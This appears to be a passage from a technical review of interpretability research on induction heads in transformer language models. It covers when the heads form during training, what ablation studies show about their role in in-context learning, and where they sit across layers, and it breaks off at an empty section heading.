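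Xu (2026) reports in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* that induction and previous-token heads form within the first 0.3–2.1% of training in three models with about a billion active parameters, and gives the details in a companion paper, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026). Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu counts a head as an induction head if it gives the right token at least 50 times as much attention as it would if it attended evenly to everything, or about 20% of its attention. The test does not measure copying.

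| Model | Tokens in the whole run | Induction heads first reported | Previous checkpoint listed | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 6.3 billion | 1.1 billion | 2.1% |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | 10 billion | 2 billion | 0.3% |
| OLMoE | 5,117 billion | 20 billion | none | 0.4% |

The percentages can be misleading because the longest of the three runs is seventeen times the length of the shortest. A head that formed after 3 billion tokens in each would have formed 1% of the way through the shortest run and 0.06% of the way through the longest. The token counts are upper limits, because the heads may have formed at any time since the previous checkpoint. OLMoE, for example, already has induction heads at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens.

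A separate measurement in the companion paper narrows the range for Pythia 1B. At 1.1 billion tokens, the head that later became the strongest put only about 4 times as much attention on the target as uniform attention would. At 2.1 billion tokens, a checkpoint that the main analysis skipped, at least one head had reached about 125 times. This agrees well with Tigges and colleagues. The data for the other two models are compatible with a similar token count, but also with one several times as large. Xu is also inconsistent about when the first head appears in OLMo, giving 2 billion tokens in one table and about 10 billion in the text.

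In a smaller model, with 124 million parameters and 89 checkpoints, Xu found five induction heads that emerged between steps 800 and 1,000 of a 17,600-step run. That is about 5% of the way through, later than the 0.3–2.1% range. Xu judged emergence by how varied a head's output had become, which usually changes somewhat before its attention pattern does. The abruptness is consistent with the phase change, but the timing suggests that there is nothing special about the first 2% of training.

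The OLMo models also provide some evidence that attention heads do not all develop in a single burst. In many trained models, a large share of the heads are attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Half of OLMo's heads were sinks only after 264 billion tokens, and half of OLMoE's only after 419 billion, more than ten times as long as it took to form three induction heads. Other *composed* heads may still form alongside induction heads, since a sink needn't depend on an earlier head as an induction head does.

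### Early induction heads that do not last

A model's induction heads can differ between the phase change and the end of training. Xu compared the heads that passed the test when induction first appeared with those that passed at the end. Of all the heads in either group, only about a third were in both. OLMoE's two strongest early heads initially gave the target more than 150 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, but by the end of training they had fallen to about 3 times and 1 time. Other heads became induction heads late, including one in OLMo's thirteenth layer that started at chance level and passed the threshold by the end. In OLMo, the low overlap reflects only such late additions, whereas in the other two models strong early heads also declined.

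Tigges and colleagues saw similar replacements in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, where some heads lost a specialised function and others took it over, with little effect on performance. In the 124-million-parameter model, however, the same five induction heads remained when training moved to a different collection of web text. This further training was short, so the heads had little time to change.

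A survey of finished models can mislead readers about which layers induction heads first formed in. If early heads fade and later ones form in other layers, the depth of the final heads reflects all of training, not just the phase change.

### Why the change is sudden

Weight updates are small and gradual, so it is not obvious why a circuit should appear all at once. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) investigated this with two-layer attention-only models on an artificial task. Each input contained images of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another image of one of those characters. The model had to give the matching label. Labels were random in every input, so the model could solve the task only by using the labels earlier in the input.

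At first the models learned only that the answer was one of the two labels in the input, and got stuck at 50% accuracy. After a long plateau the loss fell sharply, induction heads formed and accuracy reached 99.99%.

Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a toy model in which several factors have to be learned together. In the simplest version, three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* must multiply to 1, and the loss is

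$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Training changes *a* at a rate proportional to $bc(1-abc)$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. Increasing *a* hardly reduces the loss while *b* and *c* are tiny, and the same is true of the other two, so the loss barely changes for a long time. As the numbers grow, each makes the others grow faster, and the loss suddenly drops. If *b* and *c* are fixed at 1, the rate for *a* starts at 0.9, 90 times as fast, and the loss declines smoothly with no plateau.

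The researchers used a technique they call clamping to find the corresponding factors in an induction circuit. Throughout training, they replaced part of the model's computation with what a finished circuit would produce, and watched how the model learned the rest. If the loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly, the part left to learn must contain at least two pieces that depend on each other.

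| Supplied from the start | How the loss falls as the model learns the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 training iterations |
| Perfect attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The complete previous-token head | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head and copying | Nearly smooth decline |
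| The previous-token head and matching | Smooth decline |

From this they identified three pieces: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys in the induction head, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier accounts had focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy. Attention to the previous token is a common sign that an induction circuit will soon form, but supplying it alone made little difference, as the second row of the table shows.

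### What determines the timing

The three pieces also explain why the timing depends on the data. Singh and colleagues found that the model took longer to learn matching but not copying when they used more classes of characters, and longer to learn copying but not matching when they used more labels. Either change delayed the whole circuit. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models in the same way, because the model has more tokens to copy, but they did not test this.

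The number of heads had a smaller effect. A model with one active head in its second layer still learned the task, but later than one with eight. A larger model might therefore form induction heads somewhat sooner because it has more candidate heads, but there is no strong sign of this in real models. Tigges and colleagues found that beyond a certain size, larger Pythia models did not learn the four test tasks faster, and the two largest were slower to learn to track names than the mid-sized ones.

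Context length may also affect when induction heads form. In the two-layer model of *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the training time needed to form an induction head grew with the square of the context length. This may not hold for ordinary text, where many repetitions are close together however long the context is. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reported that models learned induction easily on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens. He believed that learning induction depends on how useful it is for predicting the particular dataset.

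Tigges and colleagues offer a related explanation for the similar timing across Pythia models. In one theory of learning, models acquire skills in order of how often the skills are useful. Models trained on the same text would then acquire induction at about the same point, whatever their size.

This makes the agreement across sizes less surprising. The models in the full-scale series all had a context length of 8,192 tokens and received the data in the same order, and the Pythia models likewise shared a dataset and a training setup. Timing that depends mainly on the data would be nearly the same at every size, even if large models later used their induction heads quite differently from small ones.

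## Removing induction heads and measuring the damage

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations to measure how much their models depended on individual heads. Each time, they removed a single head from one training snapshot and measured the loss on 10,000 texts. They tested only the small models because of the computation required. A larger model has more heads to test and each test takes longer, so they estimated that a model with 1,000 times as many parameters would need about 10,000 times as much computation.

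### What the small models lose

In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues also compared how each ablation and the phase change affected the loss on individual tokens. Removing an induction head moved these losses in the opposite direction from the phase change, as if undoing part of it.

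Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. The score is the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, so it can rise even when the model gets worse overall. A model can often predict a token either from its general knowledge of language or by repeating something from earlier in the text. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, induction can make up for more of the damage at the 500th token than at the 50th, because there is more earlier text to repeat.

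The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. In an attention-only model with fixed attention weights, removing a head only subtracts its terms from the logits. With MLPs, part of in-context learning may come from interactions between heads and MLPs, so the damage from removing a head doesn't isolate that head's own contribution. Removing one head at a time can also hide the importance of heads that do similar work, because the remaining heads may compensate.

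Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, taking all the paper's arguments together:

| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The corresponding table for the ablations alone has no entries for large models. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models therefore rests mainly on the training curves. Those curves have few snapshots around the phase change, so rating the evidence "medium" seems generous.

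### Few-shot tasks in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured how removing heads affects few-shot learning in two much larger models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score, without a copying test, and removed the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama and 23 or 69 in InternLM2. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

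In one task, the model has to tell strings that repeat a pair of letters, such as "Q A Q A", from random strings such as "F I O E". The labels are the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", so the model has to work out the rule from the examples. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy was as follows (guessing would give 50%):

| Heads removed | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
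| 1%, random | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| 1%, induction | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| 3%, random | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| 3%, induction | 51.5% | 72.5% |

Removing 1% of Llama's heads reduced its performance by 31.6 percentage points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 32%. Removing 3% reduced it by 39.8 points.

Literal induction can't solve this task on its own. Every label follows a colon, and the two labels are equally common, so a head that matched only on the colon would copy "Foo" as often as "Bar". The model has to pick out the labels of similar strings. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads perform fuzzy induction.

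To test this, they left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would use. For example, a head at the last colon could no longer attend to the labels after earlier colons. With 1% of heads blocked this way, accuracy on the repetition task fell to 65.3% in Llama and 72.1% in InternLM2, so blocking this one attention pattern caused most or all of the damage that removing the heads had. With 3% blocked, InternLM2's accuracy fell to 61.2%, well below its accuracy with the heads removed. This may be because a blocked head attends to something else and copies the wrong information, whereas an averaged output is fairly neutral.

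The results on ordinary language tasks are more mixed. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much a model gains from ten examples compared with none. In classifying sentences as subjective or not, removing 1% of Llama's heads cut this gain by 63.8% when they were induction heads and by 11.8% when they were chosen at random. On sentiment classification, removing induction heads eliminated the gain. But on hate-speech detection, removing them did not do clearly more damage than removing random heads.

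### Heads that represent the task

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reached a very different conclusion. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output contains a representation of the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate. Other researchers had found that adding such a representation to the residual stream can make a model perform the task even without useful examples.

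Suppose the task is to give a word's opposite. Yin and Steinhardt score a head in three steps:

1. They run many prompts with ten correct examples each, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", and average the head's output.
2. They shuffle the answers, giving "hot → small" and "big → cold", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. They run the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average from the correct prompts, and record how much the probability of the right answer goes up.

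As a formula, the score of head *a* on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ is

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the head's average output on correct prompts and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer *y*. If inserting the average raises that probability from 5% to 20%, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt.

The researchers took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5–15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, each set has about 20 heads, so a 5% overlap is one head. The scores are still related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

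This correlation complicates ablation studies, because removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that represent the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also ran ablations "with exclusion", in which they removed induction heads but kept any that were in the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads and tested it on 19 tasks, none of which they had used to select the function-vector heads.

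Without exclusion, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, followed by removing induction heads and then random heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters, and the gap between them grew with model size.

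Induction scores on the random-token test were similar at every model size, but the high-scoring heads seem to matter much less for few-shot learning in larger models.

### Induction heads that turn into function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked induction and function-vector scores through training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens, as in the study by Tigges and colleagues, but function-vector heads appeared only after about 34 billion. Function-vector scores kept rising until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy started to improve when induction heads formed and continued to do so gradually afterwards.

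Many of the heads that became function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Their induction scores were at first similar to those of dedicated induction heads, then fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction. Some of the early induction heads that Xu saw fade during training may also have become function-vector heads, but Xu did not test for this.

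Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone, a simpler mechanism that models learn first and that makes the more effective function-vector mechanism easier to learn. This would not explain why some function-vector heads have low induction scores throughout training. Alternatively, function-vector heads might combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores might fall only because they divide their attention between the two. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that function-vector heads with low induction scores matter a lot for few-shot accuracy. The study didn't test the stepping-stone hypothesis more directly by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

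### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between Olsson et al. and Yin and Steinhardt comes from how in-context learning is measured. When Yin and Steinhardt used the in-context learning score instead of few-shot accuracy, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with model size.

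*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar split when it measured the damage at each position in a 4,096-token context. The damage from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing and eventually became larger. This would be expected if a model needs to identify a task only once, while a longer text keeps adding names and phrases it can repeat.

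This explanation fits small models less well. In the smallest models they tested, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either kind of head affected the in-context learning score no more than removing random heads did. Olsson and colleagues had found a strong effect in even smaller models. The studies differ in several ways, including architecture and type of ablation, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

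The measure can't explain the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova either, because they also used few-shot accuracy. They did not exclude function-vector heads, and when Yin and Steinhardt didn't exclude them, they also found that induction heads mattered more than random ones. The heads removed from Llama-3-8B may therefore have included some that represent the task. The blocking experiment doesn't rule this out, because a function-vector head may also need to read the earlier labels to identify the task.

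But excluding heads that score highly on both tests may also understate the importance of induction. Yin and Steinhardt leave these heads in place when they remove induction heads, even if the heads contribute to the task through fuzzy induction. The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot answers and induction heads for their behaviour on random tokens. Testing on new tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

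The tasks may matter too. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the answer is always a label that already appears in the prompt, so a head can help by copying it. For a task such as giving a word's opposite, the answer is usually a new word, so copying is much less useful and a representation of the task is much more useful. Both studies could be right about the tasks they used, and running ablations with exclusion on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks would help settle the question.

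How a model was built can also change its dependence on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compared a standard model with models that gained layers during training or ran the same layers repeatedly. Removing a large enough share of the induction heads, excluding function-vector heads, lowered both few-shot accuracy and the in-context learning score more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in all three kinds of model.

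*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the single strongest induction head from each of eight small open models and measured how well the models completed copied sequences. For comparison, it removed the MLP in the same layer instead, which did at least as much damage. The paper therefore claims only that induction heads are causally involved, not that attention matters more than the MLPs.

### Counting the heads

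Xu reports 3 to 11 induction heads in models with 124 million to 1 billion active parameters and concludes that, as models get larger, the induction circuit grows more slowly than the total number of heads.

Xu's test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. A pair of tokens, A B, appears once, and the sequence ends with a second A. The model succeeds if B is its single most likely next token. Xu then removes a group of heads, chosen in most cases by the threshold of 50 times uniform attention, and repeats the test:

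| Model | Heads in total | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 124M | 144 | 6, including 3 induction heads | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 3.7% | 0.0% | not given |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 256 | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

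The accuracies are very low even before ablation. OLMo's 1.00% is 20 correct answers out of 2,000, and ablation reduced this to one correct answer. The task may be hard because only a single token matches. When a longer sequence repeats, a head can match on several recent tokens, as the induction heads in the two-layer models did.

Low baselines also make the controls unreliable. In OLMoE, removing random heads eliminated nearly three quarters of the correct answers. In Pythia 1B, removing one random set of 11 heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. Xu tried eight more random sets, which gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%, and could not find a consistent explanation. Pythia 1B must have been able to do the task better than its baseline suggests. Some of the removed heads were presumably interfering, perhaps in the same way as the heads whose removal raised the in-context learning score in the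 small models.

There is better evidence that the identified heads matter on ordinary text. Xu removed the four identified heads from OLMoE and tested the model on web text, at positions where the next token had already appeared. This affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

The evidence that circuits grow slowly is weaker. Pythia 1B is larger than Pythia 410M but has only a third as many heads, so its smaller circuit is not surprising. The circuits make up similar shares of all heads, 2.3% in Pythia 1B and 2.9% in Pythia 410M. The number of heads counted in a circuit also depends on the threshold. In Pythia 1B, removing three heads produces 94% of the effect, but eliminating all the correct answers requires removing 11. In OLMo, removing two heads has the same effect as removing Xu's three.

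### Standard and grouped-query attention

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than size. In standard attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values, called a KV head, which saves memory when the model runs. Pythia uses standard attention, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention.

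Venkatesh also used random sequences with one earlier A B pair, but measured the loss on B instead of accuracy. He removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, until he had done 80% of the possible damage:

| Model | Query heads in total | Query heads per KV head | Ablations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 1 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 7 | 2 |
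| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 7 | 6 |

Venkatesh's explanation is that removing one KV head disrupts every query head that shares it. If so, one ablation in Qwen2.5 can affect more query heads than one in Pythia. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B would affect up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. The difference between the families could then come largely from how ablations are counted. The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only a comparison of otherwise matched models could isolate the effect of attention design.

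Venkatesh's results for Pythia also seem to contradict Xu's. Xu nearly eliminated correct answers in Pythia 1B by removing three heads, while Venkatesh needed to remove 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The difference in measures probably explains much of this. In Xu's test, a correct answer becomes wrong as soon as any other token is more likely than B. In Venkatesh's test, Pythia-1.4B's loss is 5.8 nats better than chance, and losing 80% of that advantage requires B's probability to fall by a factor of more than 100. Removing a few heads could easily make an answer wrong without reducing B's probability nearly that much.

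Venkatesh's test probably failed to detect an induction circuit in a smaller model, Pythia-160M. The model did worse than chance, and he concludes that it has no functional induction heads. But Xu found that removing two heads from the same model cut accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%, and in *Reading Without a Reader* its best head had the highest induction score of all eight models, at 0.978. Venkatesh's main text reports no random-head control for induction, though he reports one for a name-tracking task.

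Other results suggest that grouped-query attention doesn't guarantee a small circuit. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* measured the probability that a model would follow one list item with the next. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which uses grouped-query attention, the probability was 0.98. Removing one induction head made little difference, and the effect wasn't clearly larger than that of removing random heads until ten heads were removed. Removing 50 induction heads lowered the probability to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it to 0.90.

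Yet *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing just over three heads from Llama-3.1-8B largely disabled its ability to recognise patterns in few-shot examples. These two models share an architecture and differ mainly in later training, so the number of heads counted as part of the circuit depends heavily on the task. Comparisons across model sizes need to use the same task, threshold and measure of damage. Venkatesh's counts within Pythia meet that condition. They rise from 22 to 28 heads as the model grows fivefold, but fall from 5.7% to 2.7% of all heads, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

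### Removing the previous-token heads

Ablation can also test whether induction heads rely on K-composition. If they do, they should fail when the previous-token heads are removed. Xu removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of the three models with a billion active parameters. Accuracy on the A B … A test fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1.00% to zero in OLMo and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that induction heads in Qwen2.5 models work less well without certain other heads that provide information about the context.

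These results fit the two-head circuit found in the small models and extend the evidence for it to models too large for anyone to have read the full circuit from the weights. However, Xu gives the same control figures for the previous-token heads as for the induction heads in all three models, even though the two sets differ in size. Xu seems to have reused the earlier controls instead of removing eight or nine random heads from the corresponding layers. Many of the previous-token heads are in the first few layers, where almost any damage affects all later layers, so part of the drop may be unrelated to induction.

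## Where induction heads lie in small and large models

In small attention-only models, induction heads are in the last layer. Olsson and colleagues report this in an appendix that plots the heads' prefix-matching scores against their depth. In small models with MLPs, once there are five or six layers, the heads are more often in the second-to-last layer. They come even earlier in the full-scale models, and in those with 24 or 40 layers, most are before the halfway point.

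The heads' relative depth falls from 1.00 in the attention-only models to 0.80 (layer 4 of 5) and 0.83 (layer 5 of 6), and then to below 0.50. Their layer number also varies, from 2 in the shallowest attention-only model to 6 in the deepest.

The appendix is compatible with both hypotheses for the step from 24 to 40 layers. Heads that stayed at layer 10 would be in the first half of both models. So would heads that stayed at 40% of the depth, which is about layer 10 in the 24-layer model and layer 16 in the 40-layer model.

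The two groups of models also differ in training length as well as depth. The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens and the full-scale ones on more than 130 billion. Induction heads can fade during training while others form elsewhere, so some of the shift towards earlier layers could come from longer training. The plots also use prefix matching without the copying test, so they include the few heads in the deepest models that attend to the right token but lower its logit.

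### Surveys of open models

In *Induction Mosaic*, Nanda ran the random-token test on about 40 open models, including several small ones he had trained, and drew a heatmap of each model with one cell per head. The heatmaps make it easy to check whether a model has heads with the induction attention pattern. They are harder to use for comparing how deep these heads lie in different models, because they have no cut-off for what counts as an induction head. The answer may depend on whether a reader looks for the first strong head, the strongest head, or the layers that contain most of the strong heads.

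Yin and Steinhardt selected the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores in each of 12 models, which had between 6 and 48 layers. These heads were generally in the early-middle layers, and the top function-vector heads were slightly deeper. This suggests that induction heads appear at a similar fraction of a model's depth rather than at a fixed layer number. Layer 6 is in the middle of a 12-layer model but in the first eighth of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, which hardly counts as early-middle. However, "early-middle" is loose and could cover a third of the network.

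Yin and Steinhardt suggest that function-vector heads lie deeper because they carry out more abstract computations, though they call this speculative. Some induction heads convert into function-vector heads during training, which could also contribute to the difference in depth. If deep induction heads convert more often than shallow ones, the remaining induction heads will be shallower on average.

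### The depths of individual heads

Several studies name the layers or heads they found, which allows a more precise comparison. Published labels usually count from zero, so L8H2 is a head in the ninth layer. The table converts layer numbers to count from one.

The studies used different measures. Xu looked for heads that give the right token many times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Venkatesh mapped average attention to the right token and described the layers with the highest values. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum used a prompt containing the same Harry Potter paragraph twice to pick out two clear examples, L12H0 in GPT-Neo-2.7B and L21H20 in GPT-2 XL. The two heads in GPT-2 small come from *Interpretability in the Wild*.

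| Model | Layers | Published location | Absolute depth (layer, from one) | Relative depth | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, attention-only | 2–6 | last layer | 2–6 | 1.00 | prefix matching |
| Anthropic, small with MLPs | 5 and 6 | mostly second-to-last | 4 and 5 | 0.80 and 0.83 | prefix matching |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | L5H5, L6H9 | 6, 7 | 0.50, 0.58 | prefix matching and contribution to the correct token |
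| GPT-2 type, 124M | 12 | L7H4, L8H5, L8H6, L8H8, L8H10 | 8, 9 | 0.67, 0.75 | at least 50 times even attention |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | L5H0, L8H2 | 6, 9 | 0.50, 0.75 | at least 30 times even attention |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | layer 8 | 9 | 0.75 | highest average attention |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | L2H11, L4H12, L12H8 | 3, 5, 13 | 0.19, 0.31, 0.81 | at least 50 times even attention |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | L4H4, L7H0, L7H1 | 5, 8, 8 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.50 | at least 50 times even attention |
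| OLMoE | 16 | L5H10, L7H0, L9H8, L12H14 | 6, 8, 10, 13 | 0.38, 0.50, 0.63, 0.81 | at least 50 times even attention |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | L7H1, L8H6, L11H14 (3 of 11 heads) | 8, 9, 12 | 0.33, 0.38, 0.50 | at least 50 times even attention |
| Anthropic, 2.7B | 24 | mostly before halfway | mostly up to 12 | mostly up to 0.50 | prefix matching |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | cluster at layers 14–20 | 15–21 | 0.54–0.75 | highest average attention |
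| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 32 | L12H0 | 13 | 0.41 | clear example on repeated text |
| Anthropic, 13B | 40 | mostly before halfway | mostly up to 20 | mostly up to 0.50 | prefix matching |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | L21H20 | 22 | 0.46 | clear example on repeated text |

The two results for Pythia-160M agree well, because the one layer that stands out in Venkatesh's heatmap contains L8H2, one of the two heads Xu identified.

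### What the table supports

Xu applied the same test to the three models with 16 layers. The first and last induction heads are in layers 3 and 13 in OLMo, 5 and 8 in Pythia-1B, and 6 and 13 in OLMoE. Since the models have the same depth, these differences must come from training data, design or chance. With this much variation, a comparison between a 12-layer and a 16-layer model is unlikely to detect an effect of depth.

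Wider comparisons within a family are more informative, but they conflict. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, the induction heads are in layers 6 and 9. If they kept their relative depth in the 24-layer Pythia-410M, they would be in layers 12 and 18. Xu names three of the larger model's 11 induction heads, in layers 8, 9 and 12, and the one in layer 9 is the strongest of the 11. Induction heads therefore seem to stay much closer to the same layer number than to the same relative depth, although the positions of the other eight could change that conclusion.

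By contrast, evidence from the GPT-2 family suggests that induction heads stay at a similar relative depth as models grow. The heads in layers 6 and 7 of GPT-2 small would correspond to layers 24 to 28 of GPT-2 XL if relative depth stayed the same, but to layers near the beginning if the layer number did. Lieberum's example in GPT-2 XL is in layer 22. One example could be unrepresentative, but Lieberum also found that potential induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo mostly start in the middle of the network.

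Neither strict rule holds, and the third hypothesis, that the heads have no fixed place, fits the table best. There does seem to be some regularity, though. The table names 24 individual heads in models with at least 12 layers, and none is in the first two or last three layers of its network. But a broad middle region is a much weaker prediction than a fixed fraction of depth. In OLMo, for example, it leaves 11 of the 16 layers as possible locations.

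### What the differing measures rule out

Even within one model, OLMo, the choice of measure changes where induction appears to lie. The first induction head has a relative depth of 0.19 and the last 0.81, so a study that reported only one of them would describe induction as early or late depending on which it chose. Induction is early when judged by the damage from ablation, because removing the heads in layers 3 and 5 does as much harm as removing all three heads.

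Rows of the table that use different measures can't be combined to show a trend. The heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B appear to lie deeper than those in Pythia-410M, but Venkatesh described a bright region of a heatmap, whereas Xu listed heads above a threshold. The models also differ in training data and attention design. An average over the whole table would be meaningless, because some rows describe one hand-picked head and others describe most of the heads in a model.

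Even rows with the same threshold need some care, because a list of depths can be complete for one model and leave out half the circuit in another. Lowering Xu's threshold from 50 to 30 times even attention adds three heads to Pythia-1B's circuit but none to OLMoE's. The additional heads matter, since removing all six reduces accuracy to 0.05%, compared with 0.25% when only the original three are removed.

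### The distance from the previous-token head

An induction head that relies on K-composition must come after a previous-token head, so the position of one limits the position of the other. Xu lists the strongest previous-token head in each model:

| Model | Layers | Strongest previous-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 124M | 12 | layer 7 | layers 8, 9 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | layer 4 | layers 6, 9 |
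| Pythia-1B | 16 | layer 4 | layers 5, 8 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | layer 6 | layers 8, 9, 12 (3 of 11 heads) |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | layer 12 | layers 3, 5, 13 |
| OLMoE | 16 | layer 9 | layers 6, 8, 10, 13 |

In the first four models, all the named induction heads come after the strongest previous-token head, and the nearest is one or two layers later. In Pythia-1B, for instance, the previous-token head L3H5 is in layer 4 and the induction head L4H4 is in layer 5. Xu removed eight previous-token heads together, so the ablation does not show whether L3H5 itself feeds L4H4, though their positions suggest that it does.

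The OLMo models don't fit this pattern. OLMo's two most important induction heads are in layers 3 and 5, but its strongest previous-token head is in layer 12. If the induction heads use K-composition, they must depend on weaker previous-token heads in earlier layers, and Xu finds some in layers 1 and 2. OLMoE's induction heads, in layers 6 and 8, also come before its strongest previous-token head, but it has another strong one in layer 1. The position of the strongest previous-token head therefore doesn't reliably predict where induction heads first appear.

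### Where induction takes effect in the residual stream

Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, looked for the depth of induction without scoring individual heads. The method has three steps:

1. Give the model a sequence of 64 random tokens that occurs twice.
2. Shrink the input vector of one token in the first copy by 5%.
3. Measure how much this changes the residual stream at every later position, after each attention part and each MLP.

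Suppose Luick shrinks the vector for the first "moss" in *violin seven moss ladder violin seven moss ladder*. In the early layers, the second copy changes most at "moss", because the two tokens are the same. Once the model uses the first "moss" to predict what comes next, the largest change moves back one place to the second "seven", where the model has to predict "moss".

In Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, most of this shift occurs between layers 15 and 20, a relative depth of 0.58 to 0.77. In GPT-2 XL, it occurs smoothly between layers 15 and 30, or 0.31 to 0.63. Luick takes two readings per layer, so the published layer numbers are about twice these. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, the peak moves back and forth several times, starting in the early layers, before it settles.

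These ranges show where the peak moves, not where the induction heads are. The peak moves only when the induction signal becomes larger than the effect of matching identical tokens, so the first induction heads could be considerably earlier. In Gemma, attention in layer 7 already causes a noticeable jump in the signal, and attention in layer 23 causes another. MLPs contribute about half of the signal over the whole network.

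Still, the result for GPT-2 XL is consistent with Lieberum's head in layer 22, which is near the middle of Luick's range. The shift starts at about layer 15 in both Gemma and GPT-2 XL, as expected if induction heads sat at a fixed layer number, but it takes 5 layers in Gemma and 15 in GPT-2 XL. The third model has no clear starting point. Luick concludes that models differ qualitatively in how they build up induction, which again favours the hypothesis that induction heads have no fixed place.

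### Training the same model again

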